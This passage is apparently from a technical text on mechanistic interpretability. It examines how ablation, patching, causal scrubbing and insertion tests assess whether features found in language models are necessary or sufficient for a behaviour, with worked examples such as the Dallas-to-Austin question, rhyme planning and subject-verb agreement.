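An ablation score depends on which units are in the circuit, but not on what the researcher believes they do. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests that explanation. The researcher states what each part of the circuit represents. The software then replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. It also replaces the activation of every part that should be irrelevant with its activation on a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. For example, if a group of features represents only that the state is Texas, its activations on a question about Houston should work equally well in the question about Dallas.

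Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, compared causal scrubbing with mean ablation and with patching in values from a matched prompt. They trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero, so that each behaviour would have a small circuit. They then used mean ablation to prune the models for 20 simple tasks. Removing the resulting circuits severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed the plain test of necessity as well as that of sufficiency.

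Patching gave good scores more easily but produced less satisfying circuits. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable is a set or a string to choose between ".add" and "+=". Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching never disturbs the part of the circuit that copies the name, and that part seems unnecessary. Similarly, a comparison between Dallas and Oakland would miss the features for naming a capital.

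Gao and colleagues' circuits did not fully pass causal scrubbing, the hardest test. In early experiments, even replacing the activations of supposedly irrelevant units with values from random inputs was a much harder test than mean ablation. They don't report figures for the comparison, so it is hard to know how far the circuits fall short. They defend mean ablation by arguing that unrealistic values should harm a circuit far more often than they help it. This argument is reasonable for sufficiency, where the circuit must work while the other units are ablated. In a necessity test, however, the circuit itself is ablated, so harm from unrealistic values can make it look more necessary than it is.

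A hypothesis can also pass causal scrubbing and be wrong. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* shows this with small artificial programs. One program adds up a list of numbers and mistakenly adds 2 to the total, so its error is always 2. The last number in the list is either 1 or −1. To test the false hypothesis that this number is irrelevant, scrubbing replaces it at random. The error falls to 0 in a quarter of cases, rises to 4 in another quarter, and stays at 2 in the rest. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis passes.

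This can only happen when the model makes mistakes, because a perfect model has no errors that scrubbing could reduce. You can detect the problem by looking at individual inputs, or by comparing the scrubbed output with the model's original output instead of the right answer. Here the scrubbed and original outputs differ by 2 in half of all cases.

Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two methods that always give the same result. If the hypothesis is only that some part of a program sorts a list, it passes whichever sorting algorithm the program uses. A hypothesis that one large group of features turns "Dallas" into "Austin" would pass whether or not the group uses Texas as an intermediate step. To test that step, the researcher has to make the Texas features a separate part of the hypothesis and swap in their activations from the question about Houston.

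## Testing whether the features are necessary

A necessity test on a per-layer transcoder feature edits only one layer. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so the researcher has to decide how many of them to edit and whether to let the layers in between respond to the edits.

### Switching off a cross-layer feature

Subtracting a feature's contribution from each layer's output while the model runs can remove the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and layer 3's output depends partly on layer 2's. Subtracting the feature's contribution at layer 2 already changes layer 3's output, so subtracting its contribution at layer 3 as well can remove some of the same effect again. Over many layers, the excess can become large.

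Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method called constrained patching. They record the MLP outputs $y^{\ell}$ from a normal run, choose a range of layers, and fix the output of every layer in that range at

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (a' - a)\,d^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the feature's original activation, $a'$ its new one and $d^{\ell}$ its decoder vector for layer $\ell$. The layers in the range can't respond to the edit, so no effect counts twice. After the range, the MLP layers compute their outputs as usual from the changed residual stream.

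Choosing where to end the range is difficult because a short range leaves out the feature's later decoder vectors, while a long one blocks the responses the researcher wants to measure. A range covering the whole model would fix every MLP output in advance. In the acronym graph, for example, the "Analytics" features raise the "DAG" logit mainly through groups such as "say DA_" and "say DAG", in layer 13 and later. Suppressing "Analytics" should therefore have less and less effect as the range extends past layer 13, because the patch stops those later features from passing the change on.

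An alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range so they can respond to the edit. It captures more of a feature's effect, but it relies on the replacement model for the responses inside the range, and errors can build up over repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching to check arrows because it limits indirect effects.

The earlier toy graph, with a logit of 2.0, shows how much the range can matter. If we ablate F1 and end the range before F3's layer, F3's input falls from 4.0 to 1.0. The edges alone predict that F3 falls to 1.0 as well, which gives a logit of 0.0. But F3 has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches off and the logit is −0.5. If the range includes F3's layer, F3's output keeps its old value and the logit falls only to 1.5. With all three features ablated the logit is 0, so F1's necessity score is −0.25 for the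 short range and 0.75 for the long one. (The score can fall below the ideal of 0 because F2 still lowers the logit after F3 has switched off.)

Reporting only the range with the largest effect, as in the acronym experiments, is a fair way to test whether a feature can matter at all, but it overstates how much the feature matters. Fixing the range in advance or reporting results for every range would remove this bias.

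### Which effects are a real test

Some effects in these experiments are almost certain to appear. With attention frozen, the direct edge from one feature to another depends only on the first feature's decoder vectors, the second feature's encoder vector and the fixed linear steps between them. Constrained patching changes the residual stream along the same decoder vectors, and the software reads the result with the same encoder vector. If the patching range ends at the second feature's layer, the result is guaranteed to agree with the graph, so the experiment checks the arithmetic but provides very little evidence about the model.

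The indirect effects of suppressing a feature are the informative part of the test. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a token. Suppressing A lowers B more or less automatically. Whether C and the token's probability also fall depends on the original model's MLP layers, which the transcoder only approximates. They may not fall, because the chain from A to C may not exist in the original model or mechanisms missing from the graph may outweigh it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

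In one of their experiments, suppressing a feature changed the output mainly through its effect on other features. Claude 3.5 Haiku was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and predicted the year 1995. The graph contained a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which the model also uses for ordinary sums, apparently because the volume number plus 1959 gives the year. Suppressing this feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but it also reduced the activity of the features for the sum, which was enough to change the prediction. Replacing it with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the year to 1998.

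Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph, one at a time, and measured the change in each later feature's activation as a share of its original value. The patch covered the ablated feature's own layer and the next two. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The average Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, was 0.72. In the examples they plotted, few pairs had high influence and no ablation effect, or the reverse.

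This is good evidence that the graphs pick out pairs of features that interact in the original model, but 0.72 probably overstates how well they predict indirect effects. The comparison includes direct effects, some of which the method guarantees. It also uses absolute values, so it doesn't test whether the graph gets the sign right. Agreement is worse many layers downstream. A stricter check would cover only pairs of features with no direct edge between them.

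*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports within-layer correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 for a related check on Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the check removes the output of the model's own components and measures how much worse the model predicts text in general.

### Suppressing parts of an addition

The graph for Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=" makes more specific predictions. One path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 ("_6") and a number ending in 9 ("_9") activate the 6 + 9 detector, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, starting from features for rough magnitudes such as "about 30". If the graph is right, disrupting the last-digit calculation should leave the size estimate mostly intact, and vice versa.

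The researchers reversed the sign of each supernode's activations in turn. Suppressing "_6" or "_9" lowered everything on the last-digit path and left the size path mostly unchanged. Suppressing the rough magnitudes lowered the size path and left the last-digit path mostly unchanged. With "_6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the correct tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "_9" should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers.

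The separation between the two paths is stronger evidence than either wrong answer. Almost any large disturbance can make a model get a sum wrong, but a general disturbance would be unlikely to leave the tens digit intact in one experiment and the last-digit path intact in another. The Dallas question showed a similar separation. Suppressing the "Dallas" features lowered the "Texas" features, left "say a capital" largely unaffected and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features lowered "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" produced answers that weren't capitals.

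### Why researchers push features below zero

All these experiments gave features negative values because Ameisen and colleagues found that setting them to zero often did not change the output meaningfully. Sometimes even reversing them was not enough. In the acronym graph, multiplying the "say _A" supernode by −1 had only a minor effect on the "DAG" logit, and an effect became visible at −5. This supernode has one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and acts on the logit through "say DA_".

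Researchers suspect that their interventions capture real mechanisms incompletely. Other features, or the error nodes, may carry part of the same signal, and a patch that ends at one layer can miss part of a feature's effect. Suppose the signal for Texas has a strength of 10 and the features found so far supply 4 of it. Setting them to zero leaves 6, multiplying them by −1 leaves 2, and multiplying them by −1.5 leaves 0. The negative multiplier makes up for features the researchers haven't found. A test that uses it supports the claim that the model depends on a Texas signal, but not that it depends on these particular features.

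But if the features supply the whole signal, multiplying them by −1 changes its strength from 10 to −10, and the output then reflects a state that the model never enters on its own. We can't tell from the change in output which of these cases applies. Setting the features to negative values can therefore show that they can control the answer, but a claim that they are necessary should rest on setting them to zero or to their values on a matched prompt.

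Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to measure how far an intervention goes. They compare a unit's activation on two matched prompts with opposite answers, $a(x)$ and $a(x')$, and give every replacement value $v$ a dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the two activations. The dose is +1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the value from the other prompt. If a transcoder feature has activation $a$ on one prompt and is off on the other, the formula reduces to $\lambda = 2v/a - 1$.

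| New value of the feature | Dose |
|---|---|
| $a$ (unchanged) | +1 |
| $a/2$ | 0 |
| 0 | −1 |
| $-a$ | −3 |
| $-4a$ | −9 |

On this scale, because the Texas features are presumably off in the Oakland question, setting them to zero in the Dallas question has the same effect as swapping in their Oakland values. Multiplying them by −4, as in the replication on Gemma-2 2B, is a much larger change. Ahmad and colleagues found that the units they studied responded roughly in proportion to the dose between +1 and −1, then levelled off beyond −1. So researchers can't work out the effect of removing a feature by scaling down the effect of reversing it. They should start at zero and report the results for every dose they test.

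### Does a model plan its rhymes?

The best-known claim from these interventions is that language models plan ahead. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted the final word. The researchers had expected the model to look for a word that fit the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the end of the line.

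When the researchers suppressed both planned words, "rabbit" and "habit", and activated a feature for "green", the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. They also traced the word "like" in the middle of the line and found that the "rabbit" features helped to produce it by activating features for comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time, often with a new sentence built around it.

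The changes in the middle of the line are the strongest evidence for planning, because a feature that only promoted "rabbit" at the end would not produce them. But the "rabbit" features are not necessary to complete the rhyme, since the model can switch to "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the planned words.

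Hanna and Ameisen turned this idea into a definition with two conditions. First, the model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write a context that suits the word, which they call backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an "Austin" feature at "Texas" might meet the first condition but would probably fail the second, because the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

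The choice between "a" and "an" is a small test of backward planning. They gave this task to five Qwen-3 models.

| Model size | Choosing "an" where it is correct | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | never; always predicts "a" | seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | sometimes, improving with size | far fewer when the model fails than when it succeeds |
| 14 billion | more than 80% of the time | many, whether it succeeds or fails |

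Hanna and Ameisen identified the planning features by a fixed rule, based on the tokens each feature promotes and the texts that activate it. When they set these features to zero on prompts that a model got right, the probability of the correct article fell if it was "an" but hardly changed if it was "a". When they multiplied the features by five on prompts that a model got wrong, the probability of "an" rose sharply. Ablating random features occasionally did some harm, but amplifying random features never helped.

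This is better evidence of necessity than the rhyme study provides, because setting the features to zero was enough to impair performance. But it covers only the half of the task where the correct article is "an". "A" is more common, so a model can usually choose it by default, and features for words such as "biologist" may be active without being needed.

An "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly because its decoder vector happens to point that way. To test this, the researchers repeated the interventions with all other features frozen. Ablation then did less damage, and amplification hurt as often as it helped, so much of the effect must pass through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". The models also planned when choosing between "is" and "are" before a number, but the results for the Spanish articles "el" and "la" were weaker.

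The results for rhyming couplets differed between Qwen-3 14B and Haiku. Qwen-3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time. Its graphs typically show little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line break make attention heads attend to the end of the first line and copy the features for its rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied those rhyme features by −3 and injected the features for another rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so it met the condition for forward planning.

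To test backward planning, they kept the words the model had written under this intervention and removed the last one. If those words prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have been more likely to produce it after them than after the original line, but they made almost no difference. The larger models did show some planning over short phrases. For example, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". Haiku may plan further ahead than these models, but the two studies also used different transcoders and tests, so the comparison doesn't establish how planning depends on a model's size or training.

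### When an ablation misses a real cause

A feature can help produce an answer and still fail a necessity test. The default "a" is a mild example, and the earlier OR case, in which either of two features is enough, is an extreme one. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so neither was a cause if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened.

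Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Backup attention heads seem to be an example of preemption. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. But a small effect can still fall below the threshold a researcher uses to decide which features matter.

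Another difficulty is that the last step in a causal chain may not depend on the first, even when each step depends on the one before. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because of ducking, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive. The toy graph would behave this way if F2's direct edge to the logit were −0.25 instead of −0.5. F2 would still raise F3, and F3 would still raise the logit, but ablating F2 would leave the logit at 2.25 because F2's direct and indirect effects would cancel out.

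This can't happen if the middle step lies on every path from the first step to the last and the first step can set the middle one to any of its values. Mueller argues that features and neurons rarely meet these conditions, because each has many inputs and many paths bypass it. So a researcher who has confirmed each arrow in a path separately still has to test the whole path. The reverse mistake is to discard a feature because ablating it doesn't change the output. Mueller traced back from a feature in Pythia 70M that helps to continue numbered lists and found earlier features for single numbers and for increasing sequences. A circuit based only on effects on the output had left out these earlier features, although they explain how the later one becomes active.

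### How redundant are the features in practice?

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, seems to report strong redundancy in GPT-2 small, again on indirect object identification. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 9 at the last token and found features that each respond strongly to one of 16 names when it is the right answer. Ablating one feature lowered the logit difference on prompts about its own name by an average of 0.67. Ablating fifteen at once lowered the average logit difference over all prompts from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the right name 98.4% of the time. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary, and that the network has redundant pathways.

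The joint ablation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The ten most selective features each respond to a different name, so on any one prompt most of them are irrelevant to the answer. If ablating each feature lowers the margin by 0.67 on its own name and has no effect on other names, ablating all ten should lower the average margin over 16 names by about 0.42. The actual drop was 0.39, close to what ten separate ablations would produce, so the result is little evidence of what happens when several features support the same name. A better test would ablate every feature that promotes "Mary" on prompts where "Mary" is the answer. The accuracy figure also doesn't reflect most of the damage, because a model with a margin of 3.7 can lose 0.67 and still be right.

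In other tasks, a few connections are necessary. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied how four models choose between a person and a thing when completing a sentence. For example, a person is more likely to follow "The bridge was inspected by the", and a thing is more likely to follow "The bridge was flooded by the". To reproduce 85% of the behaviour, a circuit needed 1.74% of the connections between attention heads and MLP layers in Qwen 3 4B, and between 7 and 13% in the other models. But ablating only the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than a tenth of the behaviour in every model, and ablating other sets of 20 did no comparable damage.

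Punzo and colleagues also removed the critical connections, and then the full circuit, and searched again for a backup, but found no strong one. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the embeddings into the first MLP layer, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Cutting a bottleneck like this does great damage, even though the decision between a person and a thing forms in later layers. The size of the damage is therefore a poor guide to where the interesting part of a computation happens.

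### Ablating features together

The remedy for redundancy is to ablate sets of features. In the circuit for identifying indirect objects, three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times the total damage of the separate ablations.

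Trying every set is impossible. A pruned graph with 55 nodes has 1,485 pairs and 26,235 triples, and the number of possible sets doubles with each extra node. Gong and colleagues reduce the work by starting from a set $S$ that the researcher already considers important. For every other unit $u$, they compare the effect of ablating it in the intact model with the effect of ablating it after $S$ has gone:

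$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \mid S\ \text{removed}) - E(u \mid S\ \text{present})$$

Here $E$ measures how much the distribution over next tokens changes. A backup scores high because it matters only when the main units are missing, while a unit that matters equally whether or not they are missing scores zero. The number of runs is proportional to the number of candidates, and the score still reflects interactions with $S$ as a whole.

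This ranking placed a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing. The result also depended on which heads were removed, falling to about 40% when Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three whose loss did similar damage.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that such heads are dormant. In four models that judged statements true or false, they weakened the one or two neurons that carried about half of the judgement, and measured the response of 81 later units. They call 52 of these units counterweights, because their contribution shifted towards supporting the judgement as the main signal weakened. Many of the 52 had opposed the judgement in the intact model, so part of the apparent repair was only the end of that opposition. Of the ten heads they could test in the circuit for indirect objects,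 seven behaved the same way and three did not. This plausibly explains much self-repair, but the evidence covers units chosen partly for the tokens they promote.

An attribution graph can show a counterweight as a feature with a negative edge, because the counterweight is active before the ablation. A dormant transcoder feature has no node in the graph, so a search restricted to the graph will not find it. Under either explanation, ablating only the main features makes them look less important than they are.

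Joint ablation also has limits. Gong and colleagues worked with whole attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 144, while a CLT can have millions of features. Their method also needs a good starting set, so it can't find two redundant features if the researcher suspects neither. And any behaviour will fail if the ablated set is large enough, so the failure is evidence of necessity only if ablating other sets of the same size and strength does less damage.

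For the Dallas question, three ablations would be very useful: setting the Texas features to zero, cutting the direct edges from Dallas to the features and logit for "Austin", and doing both. If the model still answers "Austin" after each separate ablation but not after the joint one, it has two routes to the answer and needs at least one of them. If zeroing the Texas features alone removes the answer, the direct route is not enough on this prompt.

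## Testing whether the features are sufficient

Researchers use two different tests of whether a set of features is sufficient, and a set can pass one and fail the other. In a keep-only test, they take a prompt that produces the behaviour, leave the selected features intact and ablate everything else. In an insertion test, they take a prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour, switch on the selected features and let the rest of the model run.

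In the toy graph, F1 activates F3, and both raise the logit, which is 2.0 in the intact graph. If we keep only F1, F3 is removed and the logit is just F1's direct contribution of 0.5, so F1's sufficiency score is 0.25. If we instead start with every feature off and insert F1 at its usual activation of 2, F3 receives an input of 3.0, switches on and adds 1.5 to the logit, bringing it to 2.0. F1 passes this insertion test perfectly, although F3 supplies three quarters of the logit.

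A keep-only test supports the claim that the selected features produce the behaviour on their own, given whatever information the ablated units still carry. An insertion test supports the weaker claim that the features can trigger the behaviour when the rest of the model can also contribute. The two tests are most similar when the replacement values come from a matched prompt. For example, a researcher could hold the Texas features at their activations from the Dallas question and set everything else to its value from the Oakland question. Inserting the same Texas features into the Oakland question is almost the same experiment, except that later units can change in response.

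### Subject-verb agreement

The best-known results from tests that keep only selected fine-grained units come from a benchmark that Marks and colleagues used in 2024. In this benchmark, the model has to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject in four kinds of sentence.

| Kind of sentence | Beginning | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Verb inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
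| Verb after a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Verb after a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each sentence beginning has a partner that switches the subject between singular and plural, such as "The parent". The score measures how much more likely the model is to produce the correct verb form than the wrong one.

Marks and colleagues traced sparse autoencoder features in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the behaviour. When they used neurons instead, it took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half of it. They also tested necessity, and found that ablating a few features removed the behaviour, while getting the same effect with neurons meant ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

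These results covered only the last two thirds of each circuit. Marks and colleagues left out the first third because features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different words from the ones used to find the circuit. The circuits that they interpreted by hand were also much smaller than the ones that scored well. To keep the labelling manageable, they chose circuits of 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, each with a sufficiency score of 0.21, which means that the interpreted circuits accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour.

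Arora and colleagues ran the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B, which is more than a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M. They selected neurons with RelP on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity, averaged over the four kinds of sentence. That is a tiny fraction of the candidates, since the model has about 459,000 MLP neurons and each one counts separately at every token. Passing both tests also rules out the simple AND and OR cases.

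The test shows that the 200 neurons can carry the difference between singular and plural through a model that already has everything else it needs, not that they are enough for agreement on their own. All the candidates were MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept running. Ablation set neurons to their average values over agreement sentences, and those averages can still carry the information that a verb comes next.

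Arora and colleagues also tested the connections between neurons, which were much harder to reduce to a small set. They started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections in one example, and ablated the weakest connections. With about 100,000 left, the circuit recovered just over 80% of the behaviour. A person could read through 200 neurons in a day or two, but 100,000 connections are too many to read. A small sufficient set of neurons therefore doesn't imply that the connections among them are simple.

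### What error nodes add to the claim

When Marks and colleagues tested autoencoder features, they included error nodes in the circuit, and Arora and colleagues did the same for their comparison. A high sufficiency score may therefore come from the error nodes rather than the features. If an autoencoder had learned nothing, its error would be the whole activation, and a circuit made only of error nodes would score 1. Reported circuit sizes also count an error node and a neuron as one node each, although in Llama 3.1 8B an error node is a vector of 4,096 numbers and a neuron's activation is one number.

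Marks and colleagues tested their circuits with and without the errors. Removing the attention and MLP errors did limited damage, but removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach. Their full circuits therefore support the claim that certain features are sufficient when combined with the unexplained errors.

The 200 neurons in Llama avoid this difficulty because a neuron graph has no errors. Transcoder graphs don't avoid it, and the errors enter their tests by default. Because the software ablates transcoder features by editing the MLP layer's real output $y$, ablating every feature outside a set $C$ leaves

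$$y - \sum_{i \notin C} a_i d_i = \sum_{i \in C} a_i d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $b$ is the transcoder's constant bias. The error $\varepsilon$ is still there in full. A researcher who wants to know whether the features alone are sufficient has to remove it as well, for example by replacing it with its average over related prompts.

Testing a set of features without the error terms is very demanding. Even the full replacement model for the 18-layer model matched the original on only half of the test prompts without error correction. A small set may therefore fail because the transcoder is poor, so the researcher has to report the score with and without the errors. If a set scores 0.9 with them and 0.3 without them, most of its success depends on activity that the graph doesn't explain.

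### Omitted effects can cancel

Even with no errors in the circuit, a perfect score can be an accident. Pruning the toy graph at the default threshold removed F2 and the error node and kept F1 and F3. With only those two working, F3's input is 3.0 instead of 4.0, and the logit is

$$0.5 \times 3.0 + 0.25 \times 2 = 2.0$$

The logit is 2.0, the same as in the intact graph, so the sufficiency score is 1. The omitted nodes also affect the logit, but F2's net effect of −0.25 cancels the error node's effect of +0.25. Restoring only one of them moves the logit away from 2.0.

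| Working alongside F1 and F3 | Input to F3 | Logit | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| F2 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 0.875 |
| Error node | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.125 |
| F2 and error node | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

A researcher who judged circuits only by their sufficiency scores would conclude that F2 doesn't belong, because adding it makes the score worse. The necessity test reveals the omission here. With F1 and F3 ablated, F2 lowers the logit to −0.5, which gives a necessity score of −0.25 instead of 0. Testing a second prompt would probably help too, since F2 and the error are unlikely to cancel exactly on both prompts.

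### Swapping the state in the Dallas question

The most famous insertion test uses the Dallas question, with the word "Fact" and a colon in front of it. Haiku gives "Austin" a probability of 98% as the next word. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, features for Dallas activate a group of Texas features, with some help from features for the word "state". In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group. Both groups then promote "Austin", directly and through a "say Austin" group. The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" that doesn't pass through Texas.

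The features within a group vary more than the group's name suggests. One "say Austin" feature responds to text about landmarks in central Texas, and is in that group because it promotes "Austin" more than any other token. The Texas group contains features for various aspects of the state, and the researchers checked that none was specific to Dallas or Austin. This matters because a "Texas" feature that was really about Austin would make the result of the swap trivial.

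Lindsey and colleagues found features for California by drawing a graph for the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas. They then returned to the Dallas question, set the Texas features to −2 times their activation, and set the California features to twice their activation on the Oakland question. The answer changed to "Sacramento". They repeated this with features from questions about Savannah, Vancouver, Shanghai and Thessaloniki, using the same Texas setting each time.

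| Features inserted | Multiple of their activation | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

This is good evidence that the second step exists in the real model. The researchers inserted only a place, and the model produced its capital all five times, even though the prompt still contained the word "Dallas" and the shortcut was still available.

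The swap is weaker evidence about how the model normally reaches "Austin". Texas features at −2 push against "Austin" and may cancel the shortcut's contribution along with their own. The swap also doesn't rule out that the California features promote "Sacramento" directly. Repeating the swap on a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas would separate the two explanations. The model should answer "Los Angeles" if it uses the inserted state, but "Sacramento" again if the features simply promote that word.

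Arora and colleagues repeated part of the case with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They traced back from the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the total, except for 12 excluded by hand. They picked six groups of these neurons and tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen for each group. This changed the most likely answer for every group except "state", and suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states.

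These experiments are closer to necessity tests than to the swap, because multiplying an activation can only strengthen, weaken or reverse a signal that the prompt already produces. For example, multiplying a Texas neuron's activation cannot insert the concept of California. The replication on Gemma-2 2B, which changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", matches Anthropic's experiment more closely.

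Arora and colleagues also built 50 questions of the same kind and varied just one neuron, the highest-scoring one in the "say a capital" group, between zero and twice its normal activation. On most of the questions, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This result is in some ways more convincing than the one for the groups, because the activations stayed close to their usual values and the neuron had the same role on many prompts.

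### Activations above their natural range

The natural version of the swap would set the Texas features to zero and the California features to the activations they have in the Oakland question. Ahmad and colleagues use a dose scale on which +1 is a feature's original value and −1 is its value in the matched prompt, so this swap is a dose of −1 for both groups. Inserting features at twice their activation is a dose of −3, and inserting them at eight times is a dose of −15. The tenfold insertion in Gemma-2 2B is a dose of −19.

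Like a negative multiplier, a multiple above 1 can make up for features that researchers haven't found. But this would justify a multiple of 8 only if the known features carried an eighth of the model's signal. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that places that aren't US states needed the larger multiples, and suggested that the features for these places fit less naturally into a computation about states. That is plausible, because the prompt still asked for the capital of a state.

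But large multiples can also let a weak direct effect determine the output. Suppose a feature directly adds 0.5 to the "Victoria" logit as a side effect of what it represents. At its normal activation, the feature multiplies the odds of "Victoria" by about 1.6. At eight times that activation, it adds 4 to the logit and multiplies the odds by about 55. Normalisation in the later layers would dampen this somewhat, but almost any feature that slightly raises a token's logit can make the model produce that token if the researcher amplifies the feature enough.

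The simplest precaution is to start at a multiple of 1 and report the smallest multiple that works. Inserting random features at the same strength is a useful control. Another useful test, which Hanna and Ameisen applied to their planning features, is to freeze all the later features and see how much of the effect remains. If the answer still changes, the inserted features are promoting the new answer directly, and the insertion provides little evidence about the steps in between.

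### Small circuits found by optimisation

In the toy graph, the cancellation arose by chance. A search that directly optimises the sufficiency score can select for such cancellations. With 50 optional nodes there are about $10^{15}$ possible subsets, and some will give the right output without reflecting how the model computes it.

Gao and colleagues found their circuits with a search of this kind. In the sparsest of their models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A node is a neuron, an attention channel or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They gave every node a switch, and a node that is switched off is fixed at its average activation over the training text. They then used gradient descent to adjust the switches, minimising the loss on one task plus a penalty for every node still on. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent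 to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those found by pruning ordinary models that predict text equally well.

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. The head then copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

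Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the approach with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Drori confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits that look interpretable, but cautioned that the models may not use these circuits. Earlier researchers had obtained good performance by searching for switch settings even in image networks with random weights, which have no mechanism to find.

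One of Drori's tasks was to continue sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a nonsense task the model had never learned. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but a 30-node circuit is also very small.

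The circuits for real tasks also had problems. In the intact model, the attention head that matters for "he" and "she" attends mainly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spreads its attention evenly over all the words, and the circuit works because its remaining nodes are active only on names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One separated questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the intact model, so it can't have been helping the intact model choose a question mark.

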